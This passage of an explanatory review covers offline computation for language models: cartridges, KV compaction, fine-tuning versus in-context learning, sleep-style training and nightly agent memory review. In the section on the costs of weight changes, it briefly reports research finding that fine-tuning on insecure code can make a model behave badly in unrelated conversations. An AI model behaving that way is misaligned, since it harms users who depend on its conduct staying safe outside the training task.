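Both of these methods require a network that has learned to use repeated passes. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) starts from an ordinary model, leaves its weights unchanged, and uses much more computation on each document. A cartridge is a small artificial KV cache that a server loads in place of the document's real one. It might have 2,000 positions for a 100,000-token document, and its keys and values don't have to correspond to any particular words.

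The obvious way to make one is to adjust these keys and values until the model can predict the document word for word. This let the model recite the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory than the full cache. But as with the fast weights, storing the information was not enough, and the model did badly on questions that required anything other than recitation.

Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore have the model quiz itself, in a procedure they call self-study:

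1. The software gives the model a short piece of the document, between 512 and 4,096 tokens.
2. A general instruction asks for a question, a summary, a practical use of the information, or something similar. The same instructions serve for every document.
3. The model writes a message and then a reply to it, with the piece of text in view.
4. Training adjusts the cartridge so that the model, without seeing the text, gives nearly the same probabilities for each next word as it gave with the text in view.

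The last step minimises

$$\sum_{x}\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(F(\cdot \mid \tilde{c}, x_{<i}) \,\|\, F_Z(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

where $x$ is a practice conversation, $\tilde{c}$ the piece of text and $Z$ the cartridge. The function $F$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Matching probabilities gives the cartridge more to learn from than the written replies alone. In a test on translation, it raised the score from 24.9 to 33.5 on a scale that measures overlap with a correct translation.

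Across the benchmarks, cartridges matched the quality of the full text with 38.6 times less memory on average, which let a server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second for many users with different documents. They can also cover documents too long for the window. The researchers made a cartridge from a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers, for a model with a 128,000-token window. The model translated better with the cartridge than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its window, scoring 11 points higher on the same scale. It did about as well without the cartridge when its window held a 60,000-token selection that people had made by hand for the translation task.

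A cartridge takes about 30 minutes to train on eight H100 processors for a model with 8 billion weights. That makes sense only for a document that users will ask many questions about. Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest training on processors that would otherwise be idle at night. The method still allows the model to reason in text once the cartridge is loaded.

### How much a compact cache keeps

Much of the training can be avoided. Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, select a few of the document's original keys and calculate new values for them, so that attention to the small cache gives nearly the same output as attention to the full one. Each remaining key also gets a weight, because it may have to represent dozens of others. The method computes the weights and values with standard linear algebra, without gradient descent. Judging by the timings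 of the separate stages, compacting a text of 60,000 tokens takes between about 15 seconds and 12 minutes. With the cache reduced to a fiftieth of its original size, the method beat cartridges on questions about long stories and articles. At a hundredth, cartridges did better on patient records, perhaps because their training isn't restricted to the document's original keys.

The same experiments measure what text summaries lose. On questions about research papers, Qwen3-4B scored 0.444 with the full paper and 0.104 without it. It scored 0.219 with a summary that took up 5% of the original space, and 0.416 with a compact cache of the same size. On the patient records, summaries were no better than having no document. A stronger model would probably write better summaries.

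How far a cache can shrink depends on the document. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, trained one cartridge per document for Qwen3-8B and loaded the right one for each question:

| Documents | No document | Full text | Half the size | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support notes | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.2 | 74.7 |
| Patient records | 37.5 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 80.1 | 77.3 |
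| Financial reports with tables | 2.9 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 50.7 | 23.0 |

The financial questions require exact figures, and any figure in the reports might come up, so the cartridge can safely leave out very little. A schedule of rents and service charges would probably resemble these reports more than the support notes.

Cartridges can also interfere with each other. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs of cartridges trained separately on different companies' annual reports, and found that the model could answer questions about both. Hardalov and colleagues loaded cartridges for 20 patients at once. Accuracy was 73.6% with only the right patient's cartridge loaded and 26.0% with all 20, close to the 20% expected from guessing. When they trained the cartridges together, so that the model practised ignoring the irrelevant ones, accuracy with all 20 loaded was 77.8%. A company that prepares a separate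 cartridge for each lease overnight could therefore get wrong answers to questions about the whole building.

A single cartridge can also cause problems if the user changes the subject, because it is trained only on conversations about the document and so isn't trained to leave unrelated answers unchanged. Eyuboglu and colleagues saw hardly any loss on a test of general knowledge, but Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) tested this more widely in *Cartridges++* and found that cartridges disturb unrelated answers more than the full document does. For instance, the model may attribute an invented quotation to the document while explaining something unrelated. Mixing some general conversations into the training reduces the problem. The other remedy is a small program that has to run when a question arrives, rather than overnight. It compares the question with examples of relevant and irrelevant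 ones, and removes the cartridge if the question doesn't concern the document.

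## Does reasoning over text achieve what changing the weights achieves?

A cartridge makes one document available to a model without changing the model's ordinary weights. The property company could go further and fine-tune the model overnight, training those weights on all its leases so that the model can answer a tenant at noon with no lease in its window. Reasoning at noon can rewrite a set of notes, but it can't reproduce fine-tuning, because an ordinary call doesn't change the weights. The call can read the leases instead, and researchers have compared how well models use the same facts when they are in the weights and when they are in the window.

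### The same facts in the window and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made this comparison with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They used invented facts that could not have been in its training data. In one condition, they fine-tuned the model on the facts. In the other, they left the weights unchanged and put the facts into the context window before each question, a method called in-context learning.

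One set of facts describes fictional celebrities. For some, such as Daphne Barrington, who directed a film called "A Journey Through Time", the name always comes before the description. The test gives the description, and the model has to pick the right name out of four. With the facts in its context window, the model made almost no mistakes. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The training data also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model tended to pick those names whatever the description.

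This failure, known as the reversal curse, follows from how training works. When the network learns to predict the words after "Daphne Barrington", it learns to produce the description given the name. This doesn't make the name more likely after the description. A model fine-tuned on "the tenant of flat 3 is Ms Ortiz" might therefore fail when someone asks which flat Ms Ortiz rents. But if the lease is in the context window, the model can use attention to locate her name and retrieve the flat number next to it.

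In-context learning also did much better on two-step inferences, such as concluding from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Its advantage was smaller on a larger set of facts about 110 invented categories of animals and objects. Fine-tuning by itself got some reversals right on that set, perhaps because other facts supported them. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it can guess that an eagle is a bird without reversing anything. When the documents contained only one fact about a category, having the documents in the context window hardly helped.

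On some of the tests, however, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the facts in its window than after fine-tuning on them. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) cites an experiment by Geerts and colleagues in which a model solved a task from its weights but struggled with the in-context version. Lampinen and colleagues scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, so the models couldn't write any reasoning before answering.

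In-context learning lasts only as long as the text stays in the context window. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the relevant fact may not be in the prompt.

### Drawing the inferences before training

Lampinen and colleagues also combined the two methods. Before training, they had a model reason over the documents in its window and write out what they imply:

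1. The software gives the model either a single sentence, or one document together with the rest of the data set.
2. For a sentence, the prompt asks for rephrasings and reversals. For a document, it asks for everything that follows from that document and the others.
3. The software adds the model's inferences to the original documents and fine-tunes on both.

The model might read "the tenant of flat 3 is Ms Ortiz" and write that Ms Ortiz rents flat 3. If another document allows the tenant of flat 3 to use the garden, it might add that Ms Ortiz may use the garden. The fine-tuned model can then answer questions about either fact without the documents or written reasoning.

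On the celebrity test, this raised accuracy from near zero to about the level of in-context learning. On the other tests, it often did better than in-context learning. The documents already implied everything in the new sentences, but the new sentences make those implications much easier to use. Training on each sentence separately also helped. If a document states the same fact twice in different words, the model can predict the second version from the first and learns less from it.

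The inferences help only with the questions they cover. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied other training methods, which reduce the reversal curse by having the network fill in hidden words. These methods worked only if training made the model predict the name itself. Measurements inside the networks suggested that they store a fact and its reversal as two separate entries rather than as one that works in both directions.

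Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen found in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) that the benefit doesn't spread to other documents either. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of invented categories, with 7,140 documents about each, but added inferences for only one set. On the other set, the model did no better than with plain fine-tuning. If the property company ran the overnight reasoning on half of its leases, it should not expect better answers about the other half.

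### Reasoning with memorised facts

Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether a model could instead do this reasoning after the question arrives, using facts stored only in its weights. They first fine-tuned the model on the documents and showed it a few examples of useful recall. They then applied reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever reasoning leads to correct answers. They also applied reinforcement learning to comparison models that wrote no reasoning.

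On two-step inferences, the reasoning model did about as well as a model with all the documents in its window. It can write down one fact from memory, then the other, and combine them as text. The skill also transferred to the second set of categories, on which the model had received no reinforcement learning. For these questions, then, reasoning when the question is asked could replace the inferences that the other method draws beforehand, and it worked even on documents for which no inferences had been prepared.

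Reversals were much harder. In one successful example, the model had to name a free-diver who swam with a mythical sea monster. It recalled celebrities and their descriptions one after another, rejecting an architect, a hoverboard racer and many others. This works because each check goes from name to description, the direction the model has learned. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned model failed even with 16 attempts per question. With reasoning, it found some of the names, but it rarely succeeded on a single attempt and still did far worse than a model with the text in its context window.

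The data set has only 120 names, and the researchers had trained the model to produce names from it at random. A model that has memorised thousands of tenants could not go through them all for every question. The model's memory of each description is also unreliable, so it may reject the right name or accept a wrong one.

### How Google's sleep method works

Behrouz and colleagues go beyond a single round of fine-tuning. They aim to build a model that keeps learning and regularly stops taking in new data to reorganise what it has learned. The first version of their paper appeared in September 2025, and Google Research presented the method in a post on its blog, *The sleep framework*, in October 2026.

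The network contains a chain of blocks whose weights change at different rates. For example, one block might change every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. Each change to the fast block can overwrite something it learned recently, so the software first copies that knowledge to the slower block:

1. It calculates the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It activates a small group of unused weights, called an expert, in the slower block.
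3. It trains only these new weights, so that the network with the update behaves like the network before the update.
4. It applies the update and clears the fast block's own temporary experts, which makes room for new material.

This is a form of distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually the smaller of the two. In this case it is the same model with extra weights, and the researchers call the process knowledge seeding. The student writes text $y$, and training maximises

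$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})\big]$$

The term $D$ measures how much the two networks differ in the probabilities they give each next token. The student earns the reward $r$ by continuing a text by the teacher, given only its beginning. The reward is higher if the student's continuation has the same meaning as the teacher's and if few edits would turn one into the other. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between $D$ and $r$.

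In the next stage, dreaming, the model writes its own training material by producing several texts based on a passage about a new topic. While it writes, the software switches on a randomly chosen expert unrelated to the passage, to encourage unusual connections. The software keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy then does better on a test, the text it was trained on gets a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write texts like the rewarded ones.

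The researchers describe this as improvement without human supervision. But the reward requires a test, which for a factual passage is a set of questions with known answers. A person or another model would have to write that test for a new lease.

### Which stage does the work?

Dreaming builds on SEAL, the method of *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). SEAL also has a model write its own training texts and rewards those that improve a fine-tuned copy. It has no consolidation stage, no random experts and no selection by effect on the weights. Behrouz and colleagues compared the two on questions about encyclopedia passages that the model could not see when it answered:

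| Method | Trained on one passage | Trained on 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Complete sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Dreaming accounts for most of the gain, 13.2 of 17 points with one passage and 10 of 14.3 with 200. SEAL gets most of the same benefit from a similar step. As in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the model learns far more from texts that rework the material than from the original alone. Removing the random experts or the selection step from the sleep method lowered the score by only 0.9 to 1.8 points.

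The comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, a model that reads the passage when the question arrives. The passages contain the answers, so such a model would probably score much higher than 48.9%. The results therefore show that sleep is a better way to train facts into weights, but they give no reason to do so if the text is still available.

On eight visual puzzles with five attempts each, the complete method scored 80%, compared with 72.5% for SEAL and zero for in-context learning. Its lead over SEAL was three attempts out of 40. The model was small, with about a billion weights, and the researchers had removed puzzles that it couldn't solve under standard settings.

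They also tested consolidation without dreaming on competition mathematics. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B, averaged over 16 attempts per problem:

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 | 68.1 | 42.4 |
| Complete consolidation | 79.2 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
| No imitation exercise | 76.8 | 67.9 | 45.0 |
| No reward for matching meaning | 78.9 | 69.2 | 44.5 |
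| No new weights | 78.2 | 67.9 | 44.9 |

The imitation exercise and the new weights each seem to help a little. But AIME has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and none of the parts changes the score by that much. The model presumably still reasons in text on these problems, so the training improved its in-window reasoning rather than replacing it.

### Does sleep prevent forgetting?

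Learning something new changes weights that already hold a network's older knowledge. The network can lose much of that knowledge, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Self-Adapting Language Models* reports this problem in SEAL, whose performance on earlier passages gradually declined as it was trained on one self-written update after another.

Behrouz and colleagues try to avoid this by putting new knowledge into new weights and freezing the rest during consolidation. They tested this by having a model learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, neither of which it had seen in its original training. Without sleep, the model lost most of what it had gained. It kept more with each added level of consolidation, and with three levels it translated nearly as well as models that had learned only one of the languages. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning or cartridges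 lost at least one of the languages.

Consolidation also gave the best results when a model learned to sort customer requests and encyclopedia entries into a growing number of categories. The model stayed accurate on a test with facts scattered through texts of up to 10 million tokens, but only after it was fine-tuned for that test.

These tests ran consolidation without dreaming, so they don't show whether dreaming causes forgetting. Dreaming produced most of the gain in factual knowledge, and it resembles the procedure that caused forgetting in SEAL. The researchers argue that consolidating first should protect older knowledge from dreaming. This is plausible, but the tests covered only two languages in a row, and a deployed model would go through hundreds of sleep periods. The network also needs new weights for each period, at least until it clears them.

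### Learning in the middle of a task

None of the sleep experiments gives the untrained model the same amount of time as the trained one. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026) matched the time in *Learning from Trials and Errors*, using simulated household robots. Their method, Reflective Test-Time Planning, changes weights during a task, so it isn't background computation, but the comparison does test whether more time can replace learning.

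A typical task is to pack several objects into a cupboard. A robot may put a small object in the only compartment that would fit a larger one, and find out several steps later. The system uses three copies of a model:

1. The action model proposes several actions, and a judge predicts how well each will turn out.
2. The robot carries out the action with the highest score, and an observer describes what happened.
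3. At certain points, such as when the robot leaves a room, the observer looks back and scores the earlier actions again, now that their consequences are clear.
4. The software trains the action model to favour actions with good scores, and trains the judge to predict what the observer wrote. The observer's own weights don't change.

The full method takes about three times as long per step as the plain action model, so the researchers gave the plain model three times as many steps. They also tested versions with only some of the parts:

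| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Action model alone | 8.79% |
| Action model alone, three times the steps | 8.46% |
| Training, but no scoring of proposed actions | 11.45% |
| Scoring of proposed actions, but no training | 12.52% |
| Search through possible sequences of actions, no training | 15.4% |
| Full method | 33.65% |

Judging by the percentages, there were 175 tasks. The action model completed 15 of them with either budget, and the full method completed 60. (Another table gives 10.40% for the action model alone, or two more tasks.) With extra steps, the robot mostly repeated its mistakes.

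The tripled budget is a weak test of reasoning, though, because it gave the robot more actions rather than more thought. The search is a better comparison. It looked up to three actions ahead and used five to eight times as much extra computation as the full method, but completed fewer than half as many tasks. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the search's reliance on the judge's predictions, which only contact with the real cupboard can correct. Training the judge mattered even more than training the action model. The system completed 12.2% of the tasks without training the judge, compared with 22.2% without training the action model.

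None of the versions tests a long chain of thought in a strong model that has all its earlier failures in its context window. GPT-5 completed 20.7% without any changes to its weights, the best result of any model that wasn't trained during the task, and newer models would probably do better. So the experiment shows that a small model gains a lot from learning during a task, but it leaves open whether written reasoning could produce much of the same gain in a better model.

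### Training as computation without a prompt

GPT-5 does better than the small robot model largely because of the training it had before anyone used it. Pretraining, in which a network learns to predict huge amounts of text, is by far the largest computation that runs without a user's prompt, and every later call uses its result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a trade-off in which computation during a call improves only the current answer but can go to the questions that need it most.

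Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, made an early comparison. With the same total computation, a smaller model with extra test-time compute could outperform a model 14 times its size. This held for problems on which the smaller model already had some success. A simple formula shows why that condition matters. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right is

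$$1-(1-p)^k$$

More attempts help little when the model almost never produces the right answer. If each attempt has a $p = 5\%$ chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts succeeds 92% of the time, but with $p = 0.01\%$ this falls to 0.5%.

Six months later, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a model with one billion weights could beat one with 405 billion on a set of mathematics problems. The best way to use computation at answer time depended on the model, the difficulty of the problem, and a separate model that scored the reasoning steps. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly concludes, in a simplified mathematical setting, that extra computation at answer time beats extra training if a good judge can pick the best answer, but that this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

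These studies mostly take the trained models as given. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how to train a model in the first place if it will make many attempts at each question. A model with $N$ weights that trains on $D$ tokens needs about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, and $k$ attempts need about $2Nk$ for each token. The designer therefore has to choose $N$, $D$ and $k$ so that

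$$6ND \le C_{\text{train}} \quad \text{and} \quad 2Nk \le C_{\text{inf}}$$

The $C$s are the budgets for training and for answering. A smaller model can train on more text and make more attempts within the same budgets. In the experiments, a model with 455 million weights could train on about 9 billion tokens and make two attempts, while one with 37 million weights could train on about 115 billion tokens and make 27 attempts.

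They compared models of the size that earlier rules recommend with smaller models that trained for longer, and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right:

| Test | Recommended size | Smaller, trained for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage | 27.3% (455 million weights) | 49.9% (37 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 18.4% (901 million) | 57.9% (37 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 5.8% (901 million) | 14.6% (84 million) |

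The smaller models won on all eight tests. But all the models had fewer than a billion weights, and real use would require a way to pick out the right attempt. Both columns also represent the same amount of training. The result is about how to divide the work between training and answering, and it doesn't suggest that training could be skipped.

A thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, proposes sleep-time compute and context distillation as ways to avoid the waiting and repeated work of test-time compute. Context distillation generally means training a model to behave as if certain text were in its window when it isn't.

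### What a change to the weights costs

If the property company keeps overnight notes, an employee can find and correct a wrong rent in them. Nobody can look up a rent in the weights, because it is spread over many numbers that also serve other purposes. The company can go back to an older copy of the model, but then it loses everything the model has learned since.

The side effects of fine-tuning are also hard to predict. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took versions of a model from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Some versions did behave worse, but others became slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly over pretraining. An update's effect on one version of a model may therefore be a poor predictor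 of its effect on a later version.

Training a model on its own output can also damage its reasoning. Behrouz and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues in which a model learned from a version of itself that had extra information, such as worked solutions. The model learned to express less uncertainty while reasoning. It quickly improved on problems like those in its training, but its performance on unfamiliar ones fell by up to 40%. Roberts and colleagues note that small models trained for a very long time are the best choice for many attempts per question, but are harder to fine-tune afterwards.

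Changing the weights also takes a lot of computation. SEAL has to fine-tune and test a copy of the model to evaluate each training text, which takes 30 to 45 seconds, so one machine could evaluate 640 to 960 texts in an eight-hour night. Behrouz and colleagues' consolidation takes four times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of steps, although they report that ordinary fine-tuning takes about four times as long to reach the same scores in mathematics.

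All users of a model normally share its weights. If the company trains one tenant's medical problems or unpaid rent into a shared model, the model may reveal them to another tenant. Giving each tenant a separate copy avoids this, but a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, so 1,000 tenants would need 16 TB. LoRA, a common technique, leaves the original weights alone and stores the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. With the setting that Behrouz and colleagues used, the change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes up about 3% as much space as the matrix itself. The server still has to keep track of which change belongs to which tenant, and if the change affects keys and values, it can't reuse a KV cache computed for someone else.

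## What do agents gain from reviewing their own records between sessions?

Training new facts into a model every night is expensive and hard to undo. Companies that sell agents mostly leave the weights unchanged and have a model rewrite text files using records of earlier sessions. Agents with these files often do much better than agents without them. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the review, because the agents without files usually have no access to earlier sessions.

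### A missing hyphen

Suppose the property company's assistant needs the payments for flat 3B, but the database lists the flat as "3-B". One cycle might go like this:

1. On Monday the agent searches for "3B", finds nothing, tries other spellings and eventually succeeds with the hyphen. The software saves the session as a log.
2. On Tuesday a new session has the same trouble with flat 5A. It starts with an empty context window, so the agent repeats the whole search for the right spelling.
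3. That night, a scheduled program sends both logs and the existing notes to a model, with an instruction to look for recurring mistakes, merge duplicates and correct errors. The model adds a line to the notes: flat numbers in the payments database have a hyphen.
4. On Wednesday the software loads the notes before the tenant's first message, and the agent uses the right spelling at once.

The only change during the week is one more sentence in the prompt, and the weights stay the same. Wednesday's agent could also have searched Monday's log before querying the database, but it would have had to suspect a problem first, and every later session would have had to repeat the search.

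### Two products called dreaming

Anthropic released dreaming in May 2026 as a preview for Managed Agents, its service for running agents. Unlike Google's method of the same name, it involves no training. It works on memory stores, which are folders of files. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that an agent edits these files with the same tools it uses for any others, and that an audit log records which session each note came from. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* reports that a dreaming job reads one store and up to 100 past sessions, then builds a new store without changing the old one. The customer can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first. Anthropic says the job can find patterns that a single agent can't see, such as recurring mistakes or preferences that a team shares.

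The legal software company Harvey, an early customer, reported that its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming. The agents had learned workarounds for certain file types and tools. Without dreaming, they must have finished at most about one task in six, because a completion rate can't exceed 100%. A gain this large is plausible if the same few obstacles stop most attempts, because one note can then help agents complete many tasks. But Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or say what the agents could see without dreaming. Customers also reported large gains from notes that agents write while they work. The online retailer Rakuten said that such notes cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97%.

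OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how the company's version developed in ChatGPT. From April 2024, ChatGPT could save a memory during a conversation, usually because the user asked it to. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that drew on the user's chat history, and in June 2026 it built a new memory system around that process. Users can read and correct a summary of what the system has stored.

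The new system is meant to deal with notes that go out of date. Thurrott (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the older saved memories could also contradict one another. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went there in July 2026. A model could partly do this when the question arrives, because it can easily infer that the trip is over if the note contains the trip's dates and the prompt contains today's date. The background process is more useful when the note omits the date but the chat log still has it.

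OpenAI tests whether the system carries facts forward, follows preferences and stays current. AESOP Academy (2026) reports that factual recall rose from 67.9% with the 2025 system to 82.8% with the new one. Both systems include dreaming, so the comparison doesn't show how ChatGPT would do if it only searched old chats when a question came in.

### Choosing what to write down

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a series of experiments, some of which test notes that agents write as they work, with no review afterwards. One uses a database task from CL-Bench, a benchmark for learning over a series of problems. The agent queries a database to answer a question, learns the correct answer and may then write a note. Every question starts a new session, and only a folder of notes carries over. According to 박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), a Korean summary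 of the experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.655 without the folder and 0.838 with it, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 0.644 to 0.833.

The models' notes varied a great deal. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) describes the folder of an older model, Sonnet 4.6, as a pile of scattered files with untested guesses about why an answer had been wrong. Opus 5 usually recorded a rule, how it knew the rule was right, and warnings about traps. When the researchers told Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 to record only their failures, both lost most of the benefit of having notes.

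Agents don't always use the records they have access to. Sonnet 4.6 needed more guidance, as it opened its notes less than half the time before answering. Instructing it to read them first and test its guesses nearly doubled its score. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports a rise from 0.364 to 0.641 for an older model, presumably in the same test.

Anthropic also had models play the video game Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. These are the folders after about 10,000 steps:

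| Model | Files | Folders | Badges won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 413 | 225 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9, plus an overview file | 2 | 4 |

While playing Pokémon, Sonnet 3.7 created a file for every battle, item and character it met. The game kept changing, so the notes went out of date and the model spent more and more of its time maintaining them. At one point it created six files and deleted nine in 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 recorded plans and rules it had tested, and left out anything the screen would show, such as its money and position. For example, after failing seven times to catch a very easy Pokémon, it found that a different rhythm of button presses worked and noted that it should switch after three failures.

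Fable 5 is a far stronger model and would probably have played better with any set of notes, so the comparison can't show that shorter notes caused the progress. But its choices of what to store make sense as amortization. A rule that took seven failed attempts to discover is worth storing because it is hard to work out again and will stay true. There is little reason to store the player's position, which is easy to read off the screen and soon changes.

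### The wrong side of the mountain

In another Pokémon experiment, the researchers did use dreaming. The player has to cross Mount Moon through a cave, entering on the west side and leaving on the east. A player who drops off a ledge near the entrance lands back on the earlier road and can't climb up again. Claude used a building near the entrance as a landmark but wrote in its notes that the building was on the east side. When it came out of the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain. A few steps later it fell off the ledge, and it attributed the fall to having walked too far west.

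With the wrong note in its folder, Claude went back to the earlier road three times, retreated to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City, beyond the mountain. The researchers also ran a dreaming job on the same folder, in which the model compared the notes with the game log, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected notes, Claude walked straight back to the mountain and reached Cerulean City.

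This is a single example, and the researchers chose a folder they knew contained an error. It shows how a false note can survive contrary evidence, since Claude used the note to interpret each fall. The job that found the error had the log and an instruction to check the notes against it. A program could supply both during the game, perhaps after the second fall, and the check would then be ordinary in-window reasoning. The example is therefore a good argument for checking notes against the original records, but not for doing so between sessions in particular.

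### A wiki for 420 million tokens

Anthropic's largest experiment used company documents instead of an agent's own logs. The collection came from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought, and contained about 350,000 files with 420 million tokens, enough to fill a one-million-token window 420 times. In up to 128 sessions, Opus 5 agents explored the files and built a wiki, a set of linked pages on different topics. Later sessions corrected pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the original files. The researchers then asked 25 questions and scored the answers against lists of criteria:

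| What the model could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and wiki | 61% |

The wiki alone did worse than search, even after 128 sessions. Using both worked best and took about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than search alone. The gain of eight percentage points equals two questions out of 25, so it could partly be chance.

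Building the wiki also uses tokens, so it saves tokens overall only after enough questions. Suppose each of the 128 sessions used 200,000 tokens, an invented figure that is probably low for this kind of work. The wiki would then have taken 25.6 million tokens to build, and at a saving of 20,000 tokens per question, it would take 1,280 questions to make up for that. A company with a few dozen questions would get slightly better answers but wouldn't save money.

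Preparing a wiki seems to help when an answer requires combining facts, since the wiki may already have combined them. In a test with 24 questions about company mergers, more than half the questions required facts from several documents, and many also required arithmetic or judgement. Claude met 87% of the criteria with the wiki and 73% with search alone. In another legal task, a search could usually find each required fact in a single document, and the wiki brought no clear gain. In a third task, the model turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 203-kilobyte wiki, so anyone using it had more to read than before.

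It also matters who decides what the wiki should contain. For a simulated company takeover, several agents wrote the terms of different contracts into one shared table and overwrote each other's entries. A briefing based on this wiki covered 41 of the 57 facts on the scoring list. The researchers then had Claude study the failures, revise the instructions and rebuild the wiki with a separate page for each contract and the terms quoted word for word. Lorica reports that the new version captured all 57 facts. But Claude made the revision after the failures on this task were known. A nightly job for a new set of contracts would have no scoring list to learn from, although it could reuse the improved instructions.

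### Ten days of conversation

Zou tested nightly review on conversations, which are closer to the records of a personal assistant. The study started from Erik Hoel's 2021 hypothesis that a brain risks learning the details of a repetitive day too closely, and that dreams may prevent this by replaying the day in a distorted form. Engineers do something similar when they add noise to a network's training data. If the idea carries over to agents, a model that rewrites its notes from slightly corrupted records should do better in new situations.

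The agent was Claude Opus 5.5, and it went through ten simulated days of 130,000 tokens each. Every night the model read the day's transcript and its current notes and returned a list of changes. The notes could hold 19,500 tokens after the first night and 117,000 after the tenth, limits that Zou based on how much people remember of past days. In some conditions, software corrupted 5% to 40% of the conversation's turns before the model read them. It either changed details to plausible wrong ones or put in passages from *Moby-Dick*. There were ten conditions and three conversation histories, so 30 runs in all. These are the average results after the last night:

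| Nightly process | Questions answered correctly | Questions that need several sessions |
|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 14% | 0% |
| Rewrite from the true transcript | 76% | 71% |
| Rewrite with false details in 40% of turns | 60% | 45% |
| Rewrite with random text in 40% of turns | 76% | 73% |

The random text did little harm because the model detected it. The instructions never mentioned corruption, but in one run the notes contained 112 remarks that something in the transcript looked corrupted, and no text from *Moby-Dick*. False details were much harder to detect. When some but not all of the turns containing an answer were corrupted, the agent answered 79% of the questions correctly after random text, but only 40% after false details.

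The nightly review didn't reliably catch contradictions, even when the correct version was in the same records. This may be partly because the model was instructed to keep the newer version when something had changed, and so mistook a later false detail for an update.

Zou also tested whether the agent could apply what it had learned to new tasks. In one history, the user only ever has about 15 minutes at a time. The user never gives this as an instruction, but once mentions having to leave a plant half repotted. An agent that has picked this up should split later tasks into short parts. With a clean rewrite, the agent acted on 64% of such facts in similar tasks and 53% in different ones. With corrupted transcripts, the averages ranged from 53% to 64% in similar tasks and from 36% to 44% in different ones. No kind or amount of corruption improved on the clean rewrite by more than the normal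 variation between runs, though with only 12 facts per history, the test could have missed a small benefit.

Zou suggests that the agent's general ability came from its original training, and that it applied the facts by reading its notes when it answered. If so, the nightly work kept the fact about the 15 minutes available, and the agent worked out what it meant for a new task by reasoning within its context window. The study did not test this explanation.

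### Access to the past, or work done on it

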